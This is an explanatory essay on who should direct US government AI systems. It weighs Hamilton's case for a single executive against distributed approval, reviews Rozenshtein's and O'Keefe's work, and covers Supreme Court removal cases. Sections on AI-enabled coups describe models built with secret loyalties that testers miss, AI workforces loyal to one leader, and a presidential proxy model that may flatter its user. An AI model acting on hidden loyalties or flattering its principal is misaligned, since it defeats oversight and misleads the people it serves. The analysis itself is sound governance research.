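# Energy in the executive versus distributed control of government AI

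## What it means to control government AI alone or jointly

Government AI is artificial intelligence that public bodies use in their own work, such as reviewing drug trials, drafting reports, identifying suspects and guiding weapons. Its use has grown quickly in the United States. The federal government had 2,133 uses of AI at the start of 2025, excluding the military and the intelligence agencies, according to Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026). More than 3 million people now use GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's platform. A few large agencies still account for much of the activity, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

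Many of these systems only produce text for a person to read. Others are agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, such as opening files, sending messages or changing settings on other machines. When an agent can act with the authority of the state, it matters who may tell it what to do and whether that person needs anyone else's agreement.

### Directing a system

A department head directs human staff mostly by giving orders. An AI system can be controlled in more ways, and different people can be in charge of different ones.

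Someone has to choose the model, and models differ in what they can do and what they refuse. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models so that its staff can "trust exactly what these models are going to produce", one of its IT directors said at a conference (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The available models change quickly. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work in August 2026, weeks after one of them had taken part in an autonomous digital attack.

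Someone also writes the standing instructions, which apply to every request and set what the system must refuse, which data it may open, and whose orders take priority. The developer writes some of these and trains the model to follow them. An agency can add its own but might not do so. Hickok found that the government had no guardrails for the language models on its shared USAi platform beyond those of the companies that supplied them.

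That leaves vendors with a share of the control, which the Pentagon contested in 2026 by pressing them to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with coercive measures that Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented. On 26 March, a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against its designation as a supply chain risk, according to O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that Congress has not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models.

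Within the standing instructions, officials give the system single orders, such as to search certain files or disconnect a substation. The system logs who asked for what and what it did, so anyone allowed to read the logs can catch misuse but can also see secrets. These logs may not always be preserved. Agencies must by law preserve federal records, but under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not by itself create one. That depends on what happens next, for example whether the agency relies on the output in a decision or circulates it. A query that an official ran and then dropped could therefore leave nothing that the records law protects.

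Last, someone can switch the system off.

### Sole direction and distributed control

Under sole direction, one official can instruct a government AI system, personally or through a chain of command, without anyone else's consent. If a clerk types the order for a secretary who acts for a president, the president still directs the system alone.

Distributed control is any arrangement in which more than one person or institution must approve what the system does, must be told about it, or can stop it. A key-holder is a person or body whose approval an action needs. Often not every key-holder has to agree. Under k-of-n approval, any k of the n key-holders are enough, such as two of three. A veto point is a step in the procedure where one person or body can stop an action by refusing or by doing nothing.

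Two key-holders whom the same superior can dismiss may guard well against each other's mistakes but offer little protection against the superior. A cross-branch check, held over the executive by the legislature, the courts or a body answering to them, doesn't have that weakness. It brings in people with different duties and timetables, and sometimes from different parties.

### Three requests

Three invented requests will recur, because a check that suits one of them can be useless or harmful for another.

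In the grid request, officials ask an AI system to cut off an attacker who has broken into the controls of a power grid, and they have only minutes to act. In the flood request, they ask it to send rescue teams and money after a river has burst its banks. A delay of hours matters for the rescue, and a delay of days matters for the money. Everyone can see roughly what the government is doing during the flood response.

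In the records request, an official asks the system to search combined federal records for offences by named opposition politicians. The request is not urgent, and the government may hold all the files lawfully. O'Keefe describes a system that could do this. It combines purchased data, camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications, identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It would probably find thousands of real offences, but a malicious government could also use it to pursue opponents and spare allies, and a defendant would struggle to prove selective prosecution. The example is hypothetical, but the underlying capacity is growing. *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026), a tracker from the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, lists the synthesis and analysis of sensitive data about Americans among current federal uses.

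### Five forms of check

The most useful way to distinguish checks is by when they take effect: before anyone deploys the system, before each action, when overseers learn of an action, after the action, or while it is still running. In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, which has a version of all five. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The uses it presumes to be high-impact include critical infrastructure, emergency services and the identification of criminal suspects, so all three requests would probably qualify.

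Approval before deployment determines whether a system may go into service. Under the OMB rules, an agency must test the system and assess its impact, a reviewer who had no part in the development must comment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The Pentagon requires more signatures for autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and three must approve it before fielding, with two of the officials the same at both stages, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review in case of "urgent military need". This rule may change, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive that contains it, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports.

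O'Keefe would have Congress give this kind of approval. Congress would ban AI by default from certain "Protected Use Cases", possibly including criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and prosecution. It would then pass ordinary legislation to approve particular systems for these uses, with terms on who may use them, for what purposes and with what safeguards. This wouldn't delay the response to an emergency, because Congress would have approved the system months earlier. But a system approved for honest investigations could also run the records request, unless the terms ruled that out and somebody enforced them.

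Requiring approval before each action closes that gap but causes delay. NIST, the federal standards agency, calls this dual authorization in its catalogue of security controls. A command runs only after two authorised people have approved it. The control is meant to reduce the danger from insiders, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion less likely. It also tells organisations to weigh the risk of using dual authorization where public safety needs an immediate response. For automated safety mechanisms that must act at once, OMB accepts that human approval of each activation "would not be practicable". The grid request is close to that case.

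Approvals also require staff. Will reported that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts and proposed giving AI agents minimal privileges and monitoring them continuously. A senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep humans in the loop.

Notification gives the facts to someone who may have the power to act on them, but does not itself stop anything. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, summarises a provision that requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the congressional defence committees of any waiver of the autonomous-weapons directive within 30 days, with the reason, the system and the expected duration. That is soon enough for the committees to question a standing practice, but would be far too late to stop a single use of force.

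Auditors, courts or an appeals office can review an action after it has gone ahead, looking for mistakes and abuse. OMB requires continuing monitoring and, where appropriate, timely human review for people harmed by an AI-enabled decision. Later review works tolerably for the flood request, because an auditor can see which towns got money and recover some of what was misspent. It works badly for the records request if the findings have leaked or a prosecution has begun before the review takes place.

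A power to stop lets someone halt a system or an action under way. Agencies must discontinue high-impact AI that fails the minimum practices, and an agency's chief AI officer can revoke a waiver at any time. If the holder of a stop power does not respond, the action continues, whereas under an approval rule it waits if a key-holder does not respond.

Everyone who can check the use of AI under the OMB rules works in the executive branch. The reviewer belongs to the same agency, the agency head chooses the chief AI officer who can waive a requirement, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. Such rules can catch a careless programme manager or a rogue analyst, but they offer much less protection against an order from the top, because the people at the top can rewrite them.

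### False block and missed abuse

Any check can fail by stopping a legitimate action (a false block) or by letting an abusive one through (a missed abuse). With no check, there are no false blocks, but every abuse gets through.

An example with invented numbers shows how the approval rule affects the two errors. Suppose each key-holder, judging independently, wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests and wrongly approves 30% of abusive ones. If each approves a request with probability q, the chance that at least two of three approve it is 3q²(1 − q) + q³. For an abusive request, q is 0.3, so the chance is 21.6%. Similar calculations give the chances under the other rules.

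| Approval rule | Legitimate requests blocked | Abusive requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| A single key-holder | 5% | 30% |
| Any one of three | 0.01% | 65.7% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 21.6% |
| All three | 14.3% | 2.7% |

With three key-holders, requiring more signatures stops more abusive requests but also blocks more legitimate ones, because key-holders often cannot confidently tell the two apart. This tradeoff is usual but not inevitable. Requiring two of three signatures leads to fewer errors of both kinds than relying on a single key-holder, because one person's mistake no longer decides the outcome. Giving the same key-holders better evidence would also reduce both kinds of error.

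However, these percentages depend heavily on the assumption that the three approvers decide independently. Three appointees who fear the same boss will tend to approve the same abusive request, which pushes the rate at which all three miss an abuse back up towards 30%. Three politicians from a hostile party might all refuse the same legitimate request. The percentages also leave out delay. Approving the grid request after an hour has the same effect as a false block.

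### Why share control, and why not

One argument for distributed control is the risk of coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought, observes that even dictators need people to fight and administer for them, and that those people can refuse. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of a military regime in Ghana that handed back power after much of society stopped cooperating. Sufficiently capable AI could replace the people who refuse. Davidson worries as much about an "executive coup", in which an elected leader removes the checks on the office one by one, as about a military coup.

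The report names three risk factors. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. Developers could build in secret loyalties that testers fail to find. A few people could gain exclusive access to AI with exceptional ability in strategy, hacking or weapons design. Joint approval most directly addresses open loyalty to one leader. It does little about secret loyalty, since a system that follows someone else's hidden orders will act without the required officials' approval.

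Forethought therefore recommends that governments use procurement, regulation and legislation to make developers audit for secret loyalties and guard against misuse, and that they build technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature. It says that government AI should not serve partisan interests, that military AI should come from several providers, and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. To prevent such control, the report suggests either giving small groups of autonomous weapons to different officers, so that a general must still work through human subordinates, or requiring several people to approve orders to large groups, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones. It also advises against merging frontier AI development into one central project unless other risks make that necessary.

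All this is based on argument and scenarios rather than recorded events. The April 2025 report ties all three risk factors to AI much more capable than what existed then. It expresses uncertainty about which rules would work best, and concedes that overcautious rules could greatly reduce productivity, which would make them easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. Its rule on distributed command concerns weapons, so applying joint approval to benefit payments or flood relief requires a further argument.

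The same institute had published the opposite worry two weeks earlier. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that a government slow to adopt AI will be unable to handle fast-moving crises, and will then adopt it in a rush, with less testing, when one arrives. Agencies short of capacity will drop safeguards that are too burdensome, most likely in the very emergency the safeguards were designed for. Alexander Hamilton defended a single, energetic president on similar grounds in 1788. Refusing a request can harm people stranded by the flood as much as granting a corrupt one. O'Keefe, who wants Congress to hold a key, would exempt the work of many agencies from the approval rule, and calls it reasonable to worry that a gridlocked legislature would cripple the state's capacity to act.

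## Hamilton's argument for a single executive, applied to AI

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay, writing as "Publius", published *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the proposed US Constitution. Hamilton's *The Federalist 70*, which appeared on 15 March 1788, defends placing the executive power in one president. Some people at the time thought a vigorous executive had no place in a republic. Others wanted the president to need the consent of a council.

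### The argument premise by premise

Hamilton begins by arguing that good government needs energy, by which he means roughly the ability to act firmly and promptly. An energetic executive can repel foreign attacks, administer the laws steadily, and protect property and liberty from factions strong enough to obstruct justice. He therefore does not think a republic must give up freedom to have such an executive.

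Hamilton says energy in the executive requires unity, a long enough term of office, adequate funds and sufficient powers. He also sets two conditions for safety, which are dependence on the people and responsibility. Most of the essay concerns unity. He expects nobody to dispute that one man acts with far more decision, activity, secrecy and dispatch than any larger number, and that these qualities weaken as the number grows.

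A country can lose unity in its executive in two ways. It can give executive power to two or more equals, as Rome did with its consuls, or give it in name to one man who depends on a council, whose members are then key-holders.

The historical evidence is thin, as Hamilton partly admits. The Achaeans, a league of Greek cities, tried having two praetors and abolished one. Rome's consuls quarreled, but so seldom and with so little damage that he calls it a "matter of astonishment". He credits this partly to their common class interest and partly to their habit of dividing the work, with one consul governing Rome while the other commanded in the provinces. Dividing responsibilities lets several powerful people coexist without vetoes over each other. Forethought's proposal to put small groups of autonomous weapons under different officers works similarly.

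He then turns from history to psychology, arguing that people oppose plans they had no hand in making or that someone they dislike has made. If they are consulted and then overruled, they feel honour-bound to see the plan fail. A cabal on a council could paralyse the administration, and differences of opinion alone would make it habitually weak. He concedes that these objections apply less strongly to a council than to two equal magistrates.

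Hamilton also thought a single executive was safer than a council. He argued that a group protects the public only if it is too large to collude, and the proposed councils would have had only six to twelve members. An "artful leader" could unite so few people, and their combined influence would make them more dangerous than one man. The public can also watch one man more closely, and he cannot hide his faults behind colleagues. The same reasoning applies when several people hold the keys to an AI system but all fear the same boss.

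### Where Hamilton accepted delay and shared power

In a legislature, Hamilton wrote, "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement makes members deliberate and restrains the majority. Opposition there also ends once members pass a law, whereas dissenters in the executive can keep obstructing a measure until it is fully carried out.

Writing a government AI system's standing instructions is closer to legislating than to executing, even when an executive agency does it, and a few weeks of argument over the text may improve it. An order to disconnect a substation, by contrast, carries out rules that already exist. Hamilton's reasoning therefore supports giving several people control over the instructions and one person control over the order, at least when the order is as urgent as the grid request.

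Hamilton also defended shared power over some of the president's own acts. The Constitution lets the president make treaties only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. In *The Federalist 75*, he describes a treaty as a contract between nations that has the force of law, so making one is neither quite executing the laws nor quite enacting them. He warns that a president who will return to private life after four years might betray the country's interests for money or for a foreign power's help. He concludes that the president and Senate together offer more security than either would alone.

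But he did not want to add more key-holders. He thought the House of Representatives was too large and changeable to act secretly and quickly. He also opposed requiring two-thirds of all senators, present or not, because absences would push the rule towards unanimity. With thirteen states and 26 senators, a treaty would need 18 votes. If only 18 senators attended, each of them would have a veto. Under the Constitution's rule, which requires two-thirds of those present, 12 votes would be enough. He wrote that political bodies requiring unanimity had a history of "impotence, perplexity and disorder".

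Hamilton favoured splitting the task of making appointments. The president alone nominates, so everyone knows whose choice it was, and the Senate can only accept or refuse. In *The Federalist 76*, he predicted that the Senate would rarely refuse. He expected the check to work mostly before a nomination was made, because a president who had to defend a nominee before an independent body would be ashamed to put forward a crony.

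Pardons for treason were a harder case. In *The Federalist 74*, Hamilton grants that there are "strong reasons" to require the legislature's consent, among them that the president might have connived at the treason. He still left the power with the president, mainly because a well-timed pardon can end a rebellion and a legislature takes too long to convene: "The loss of a week, a day, an hour, may sometimes be fatal." He considered having legislators authorise the president beforehand, but doubted that this was constitutional and feared it would lead rebels to expect mercy. That fear does not apply to the grid request, because a published rule that lets officials cut off an intruder does not encourage intruders.

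In *The Federalist 77*, Hamilton claimed that the president would answer to a branch of the legislature in the only cases where abuse "was materially to be feared". His list was short, and the records request would be a reasonable addition, since it is not urgent and its main danger is abuse.

### Madison's rival interests

Madison's *Federalist 51* is the classic reply to anyone who would trust a single officeholder, although it appeared on 6 February 1788, five weeks before *Federalist 70*. Madison argues that a government must be able to control the governed and must also control itself. Elections are the main safeguard but not a sufficient one, so officials in each branch need both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." To keep the branches independent, each should have as little say as possible in appointing the others'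 members or setting their pay.

Hamilton and Madison were closer on executive power than this pairing suggests. Madison thought the legislature was the strongest branch in a republic, so he wanted to strengthen the executive. But he was wary of giving the president an absolute veto, because a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might treacherously abuse it on extraordinary ones. Any person or body with a veto over government AI could fail in the same ways.

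Madison and Hamilton differed more over the president's subordinates. Madison approved of arranging lesser offices so that each checks another and every official's private interest helps guard the public's rights. In *The Federalist 72*, Hamilton described department heads as the president's "assistants or deputies," who work under his supervision.

Madison's method needs officials with something of their own to protect, such as a career or a reputation. An AI agent built only to obey has no such interest. If obedient agents replaced the staff of two rival offices and took orders from the same person, the offices would remain formally separate, but neither would check the other.

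### From a human staff to an AI one

Hamilton's president could decide alone but had to act through other people. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, used to the Army, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and "nothing will happen". In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) uses this remark to argue that the real limit on presidential power has always been practical. One person cannot supervise nearly 3 million employees, who can stall, misread instructions, quietly resist or not know what the president wants.

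Rozenshtein describes five mechanisms through which AI would concentrate power in the presidency:

- **Emergency powers.** Fast AI-enabled attacks would justify using them more often, and the surveillance that officials set up in a crisis would outlast it.
- **Perfect enforcement.** Automated systems could pursue every violation of laws whose harsh penalties Congress wrote on the assumption that prosecutors would be selective.
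- **Information dominance.** The government could flood public debate with messages tailored to each citizen.
- **The national security black box.** Official secrecy would surround models that even their designers cannot fully explain, which would leave Congress and the courts little to examine.
- **The cognitive proxy.** A model of the president's preferences would shape decisions throughout the executive branch.

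The cognitive proxy matters most for the question of who directs the system, because it increases the president's control over staff, while the other mechanisms expand what a president can do. Developers would train the model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and officials would have to check their memos and recommendations against it. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most studious presidents have had the attention for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. Officials could use the model to get a presidential view on matters the president had never thought about, such as wetland permits or organic labels. Aides would keep it accurate by showing the president a sample of its decisions.

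There is little evidence that any president has built such a system. In the lecture, Rozenshtein says that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, used a Meta model to classify employees' replies to a mass email. In a later conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that he was relying on press reports and did not know how far the effort had got. Goldsmith doubted that the government had the competence to build a working proxy within three to five years. Rozenshtein agreed that full control was unlikely by then, but said that even a 10% more powerful executive would matter a great deal. He estimated that the agents of that time, late 2025, could work alone for only minutes. Agents have since become able to handle much longer tasks.

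An AI staff would also weaken Hamilton's link between unity and dispatch. In one of Rozenshtein's scenarios, a foreign AI probes the controls of the eastern US power grid at 3:47 a.m. An American military system detects it within 30 milliseconds, chooses a counterattack under authority that officials delegated earlier, and disrupts the attacker's military networks within three minutes. An officer learns of this at 3:51 and the president at breakfast. Neither a lone president nor a committee could decide that fast. The human decisions that matter are the rules officials set when they delegated the authority, and several people would have had time to agree on those.

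Secrecy becomes much easier with AI, which is one of the changes that worry O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*. They expect that, by default, AI systems would provide none of the checks that human employees do. Human employees can go to the press or to Congress, as some did over the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. They also have reason to refuse an unlawful order, because the law protects them from punishment at work if they refuse and a later administration might prosecute them if they obey. They work slowly enough that a court may have time to step in. Outsiders can usually establish that a person is a federal officer, whereas an AI agent could hack a politician's accounts without revealing whom it worked for.

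An order is more likely to stay secret when fewer people handle it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an abusive order passes through 50 officials, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. If AI does the work of all but three of them, the chance rises to 86%. Lawful secrets become safer too. If each official has a 1% chance of leaking a lawful operation, the chance of a leak falls from 39% with 50 officials to 3% with three.

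### The democratic case for tighter control

Unelected officials can also slow a policy that voters chose, and an AI staff would end that. Goldsmith said, "The president's elected; the bureaucracy isn't." He asked why the result should be called dictatorship if the law constrains the AI as well. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on a similar idea in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), writing that only removable subordinates stay accountable to the president, "and the President to the people" (quoted by Ballotpedia).

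Rozenshtein thinks it is a bad premise that the president alone speaks for the entire nation, though he had acknowledged that, if it were true, a system that copies the president's preferences into millions of decisions would be the height of democratic accountability. He described to Goldsmith an alternative view, in which a balance between the president, Congress and the career staff better expresses the public's will. He also said that Goldsmith's argument depends heavily on its condition about the law, since it is unclear how to build an AI that reliably follows the law and Congress might not require one.

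Policy could also swing sharply with each change of president. In *The Federalist 72*, Hamilton warned that new presidents would want to replace their predecessors' people, causing a "disgraceful and ruinous mutability in the administration". With AI, the change could be much faster, because a new president's aides could rewrite a model's instructions in an afternoon rather than spend months replacing thousands of officials.

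Voters might get less control than the democratic case promises, because a proxy has to predict what the president would want. Goldsmith recalled President Trump saying that he would not have wanted a second military strike on a boat in September 2025. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have ordered it, provided it brought no bad publicity. An expert's guess therefore did not match the president's own statement, even in a widely reported case. A proxy would make thousands of such predictions in cases that nobody was watching. Rozenshtein answers that it need only predict better than the present staff, and he expects it to do best on obscure matters, where no political appointee is trying to work out the president's wishes. That may be right, but voters would then be holding the president to account for choices that the president never made.

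In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli replied to Rozenshtein that the bigger change would come from information flowing up to the president. He imagines a group of AI agents, perhaps one for each department, that draw on classified and unclassified data and advise the president through a single interface. Such a system would help the democratic case, because a president who knows what the agencies are doing can better answer for it, though DiNapoli does not himself claim that it would be more democratic.

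The same model could take decisions away from the president in practice. DiNapoli warns that it might flatter its user and asks whether a president who came to defer to it would be abdicating the office. He cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 44% of senior executives said AI insights would lead them to override a decision they had already planned. Few rules would prevent this, because most limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president need not obey.

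### One decision-maker and perfect obedience

Some of Hamilton's argument does favour a staff that never refuses. He objected to dissent that obstructs a measure after the decision, and a clerk who stalls a lawful order does this by exercising a veto that no law created. Habits of stalling also delay good orders as well as bad ones, so they would slow payments to flooded towns as well as a search of opponents' records.

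Hamilton was arguing about whose consent the president should need, and a president does not need a clerk's consent. If one official refuses an order, the president can give the task to another and is still the only decision-maker. The refusal causes delay and may attract attention, so the president has to decide whether the order is worth defending in public.

Hamilton's case for the safety of a single executive depends on subordinates who don't always obey. He wrote that one man is less dangerous than a council because alone he cannot gather "so great a mass of influence". A president with millions of compliant AI agents could gather that influence without any associates. Hamilton also expected the public to watch a lone executive more closely, but much of what the public learns comes from the people who work for him, whom AI agents could replace. Such agents therefore weaken his premises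 about safety, even though they strengthen his premises about energy.

Hamilton also expected solitary power to make its holder careful. He wrote in *The Federalist 74* that a president would be scrupulous about pardons, knowing that someone's fate depended on "his sole fiat". When an AI proxy settles thousands of asylum claims, the president never has to decide one person's fate alone.

Hamilton also did not count devotion to the president among an official's merits. In *The Federalist 76* he hoped that the Senate would keep out candidates pliant enough to become "the obsequious instruments of his pleasure". In *The Federalist 77* he assumed that a president would need the Senate's consent to dismiss officers, a reading that Congress rejected in 1789. These passages don't settle how his argument applies to AI, because he was attacking favouritism and the favourites he had in mind were unfit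 as well as pliant, whereas a capable AI system could be pliant and good at the job.

Rozenshtein goes further and asks whether bureaucratic friction is "a feature, not a bug", with slack, professional independence and expert dissent protecting the country from tyranny. The scandals that O'Keefe and colleagues list give this some support, but someone spoke up in all of them, so they cannot show how often officials stay silent about an abuse or frustrate a good policy. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open when friction is essential to liberty.

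Designers could also replace some accidental friction with deliberate limits built into the AI. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could automatically comply with court orders, send updates to congressional committees or report abuses to Congress. A system that refuses illegal orders would be compatible with a single executive, since the president would not need anyone else's consent to give lawful orders. Hamilton made a similar distinction in *The Federalist 71*, where he wanted an executive "subordinate to the laws" but not "dependent on the legislative body".

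Such a system might still carry out the records request, because each search could pass a legal check on its own. The abuse lies in the choice of names. A human analyst might notice that the people named all belong to one party and ask why.

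## Which checks on executive AI the US Constitution permits

Congress could bring a person back into such a search by requiring someone's approval before an AI system looks for offences by named people. But the Constitution limits whom Congress can choose to give that approval. One group of Supreme Court cases concerns whether Congress can protect an official from dismissal by the president, and another concerns whether Congress, or someone who answers to it, can hold the power of approval itself. These cases arose from disputes about postmasters, trade regulators, immigrants and airports, so applying them to government AI requires reasoning by analogy.

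### Whom the president can dismiss

The Constitution sets out how presidents appoint officers, but the only method of removal it mentions is impeachment. The First Congress debated removal in 1789 while creating the first departments. Some members wanted the Senate to consent to each dismissal, others thought Congress could set whatever rule it liked, and Madison argued that the president's executive power included dismissal. Madison's side won a bill worded as if the president already had that power. Judges still disagree about how much the bill settled.

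In 1876 Congress required presidents to get the Senate's consent before dismissing a postmaster. Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without it, and Myers sued for his pay. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled against him and struck down the law. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that presidents cannot see that the laws are carried out unless they can remove the people who carry them out.

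Nine years later the Court allowed a large exception. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed this only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Court upheld this restriction because it considered the commission's work partly legislative and partly judicial rather than executive. Congress later created dozens of agencies led by commissioners who were also protected from dismissal at will.

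In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld, 7–1, a law that let a panel of judges appoint an independent counsel to investigate senior executive officials. The attorney general could dismiss the counsel only for good cause. The Court asked whether limiting dismissal in this way unduly interfered with the president's work, not whether the counsel's power was executive.

In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), a more sceptical Court refused to let Congress protect an agency's sole director from removal at will. It now recognised only two exceptions to the president's removal power, for expert commissions without substantial executive power and for "inferior officers" with limited duties. An inferior officer has significant legal authority but works under a principal officer, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent.

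The Supreme Court ended the exception for commissions on 29 June 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that President Trump could dismiss the FTC's two Democratic members. He had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya in March 2025, saying that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot run the government alone and needs subordinates to use that power on the president's behalf. If they could keep their posts while using it against the president's wishes, they would resemble the council that Hamilton rejected in *Federalist 70*, and voters would not know whom to blame. The majority held that the FTC does executive work when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies for penalties, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Its reasoning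 is the core of the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control everyone who exercises executive power.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, replied in dissent that the Constitution does not address dismissal and leaves the matter to Congress and the president. More than a dozen presidents had accepted commissions whose members were protected from dismissal, and still influenced those commissions by choosing the chairs and shaping the budgets. She also warned that other safeguards would fail without this protection. If a rule prevents one party from filling every seat, a president can defeat it by dismissing the other party's members. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two commissioners left, both Republicans.

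### What the Court left open

The majority did not say how far down the hierarchy its rule goes. *Slaughter's Silence* (Bednar, 2026) observes that Roberts's phrase for those under the president, "subordinates", could cover a border agent or a benefits clerk. Bednar thinks the best reading covers only principal officers, but notes that Roberts left out the reassurance about the civil service that some earlier opinions gave. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that some of the language was "exceptionally broad".

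A federal trial court in Virginia issued one of the first rulings on the question. Mary Comans had been chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the kind of official who might hold a key to the money in the flood request. The administration fired her in February 2025 and argued that Congress could not protect her. Judge Michael Nachmanoff disagreed, relying on *United States v. Perkins*, an 1886 decision in favour of a naval cadet engineer. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, think he was right but expect the question to reach the Supreme Court.

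The justices also left open whether Congress can protect judges of "non-Article III courts", such as the Tax Court, who lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges. They acknowledged that the rule might not cover functions traditionally performed outside the executive branch.

They accepted one such function the same day. President Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, over alleged mortgage fraud before she took office. She was the first governor a president had fired in the bank's 111-year history, according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The law allows removal only "for cause". The Court voted 5–4 to let her stay while her lawsuit continued, because the president had not given her proper notice and a hearing. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises the minimum process required as some explanation of the evidence, some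 way to respond and a deadline. The majority did not decide whether the allegation was true or would justify removal.

The Court did uphold the protection itself, reasoning that the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early presidents did not fully control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*.

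An AI commission would struggle to qualify for this exception, because it would need a similar body from the founding era as a precedent. The nearest candidates are two executive boards on which early Congresses put the chief justice, one concerned with the Mint and one with the public debt. They offer little help, because the majority in *Slaughter* said that the president could have removed the chief justice from those boards, though not from the bench.

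### Why Congress cannot hold the key itself

Congress can block an executive action by passing a law, but this requires both houses and either the president's signature or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. For about fifty years, Congress also used a shortcut called the legislative veto. A law would give the executive a power and let one house, both houses or a committee cancel particular uses of it without the president's signature.

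*INS v. Chadha* (1983) struck down the legislative veto. An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, remain in the country, and the House of Representatives cancelled that decision by passing a resolution. The Court held that Congress cannot change a person's legal rights unless both houses pass a bill and present it to the president. The political branches had by then adopted nearly 300 legislative vetoes, including one in the National Emergencies Act, but the Court gave this long practice little weight. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the House had in effect judged individual cases without a court's safeguards. A congressional committee that ruled on AI searches of named people would invite the same objection.

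Congress next tried giving the power to one of its own officials. The Comptroller General heads the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress. A 1985 law let the Comptroller General determine spending cuts that the president then had to order. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court struck this down because Congress could dismiss the Comptroller General and so controlled someone who was carrying out the law. Justice Byron White argued in dissent that Congress had little real control, because a dismissal required a joint resolution, which the president could veto.

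In *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot obtain a veto indirectly by giving it to a board of its own members. Congress had leased two federal airports to a regional authority on condition that a board of nine members of Congress could veto its major decisions. The nine nominally served as individuals representing airport users, but the Court treated the board as an agent of Congress. If the veto was executive, agents of Congress could not use it, and if it was legislative, both houses and the president had to take part. A board of senators and representatives with a veto over government AI would face the same objection, whatever Congress called it.

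### When Congress forbids an action

Congress can still affect how much power a president may claim. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so. Judges still use the three categories that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a concurring opinion. If Congress has authorised an action, the president has the most power, because their own authority combines with whatever Congress can give. If Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, the president must rely on independent powers in a "zone of twilight" where both branches may have authority. If Congress has forbidden the action, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", and the president wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's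 control.

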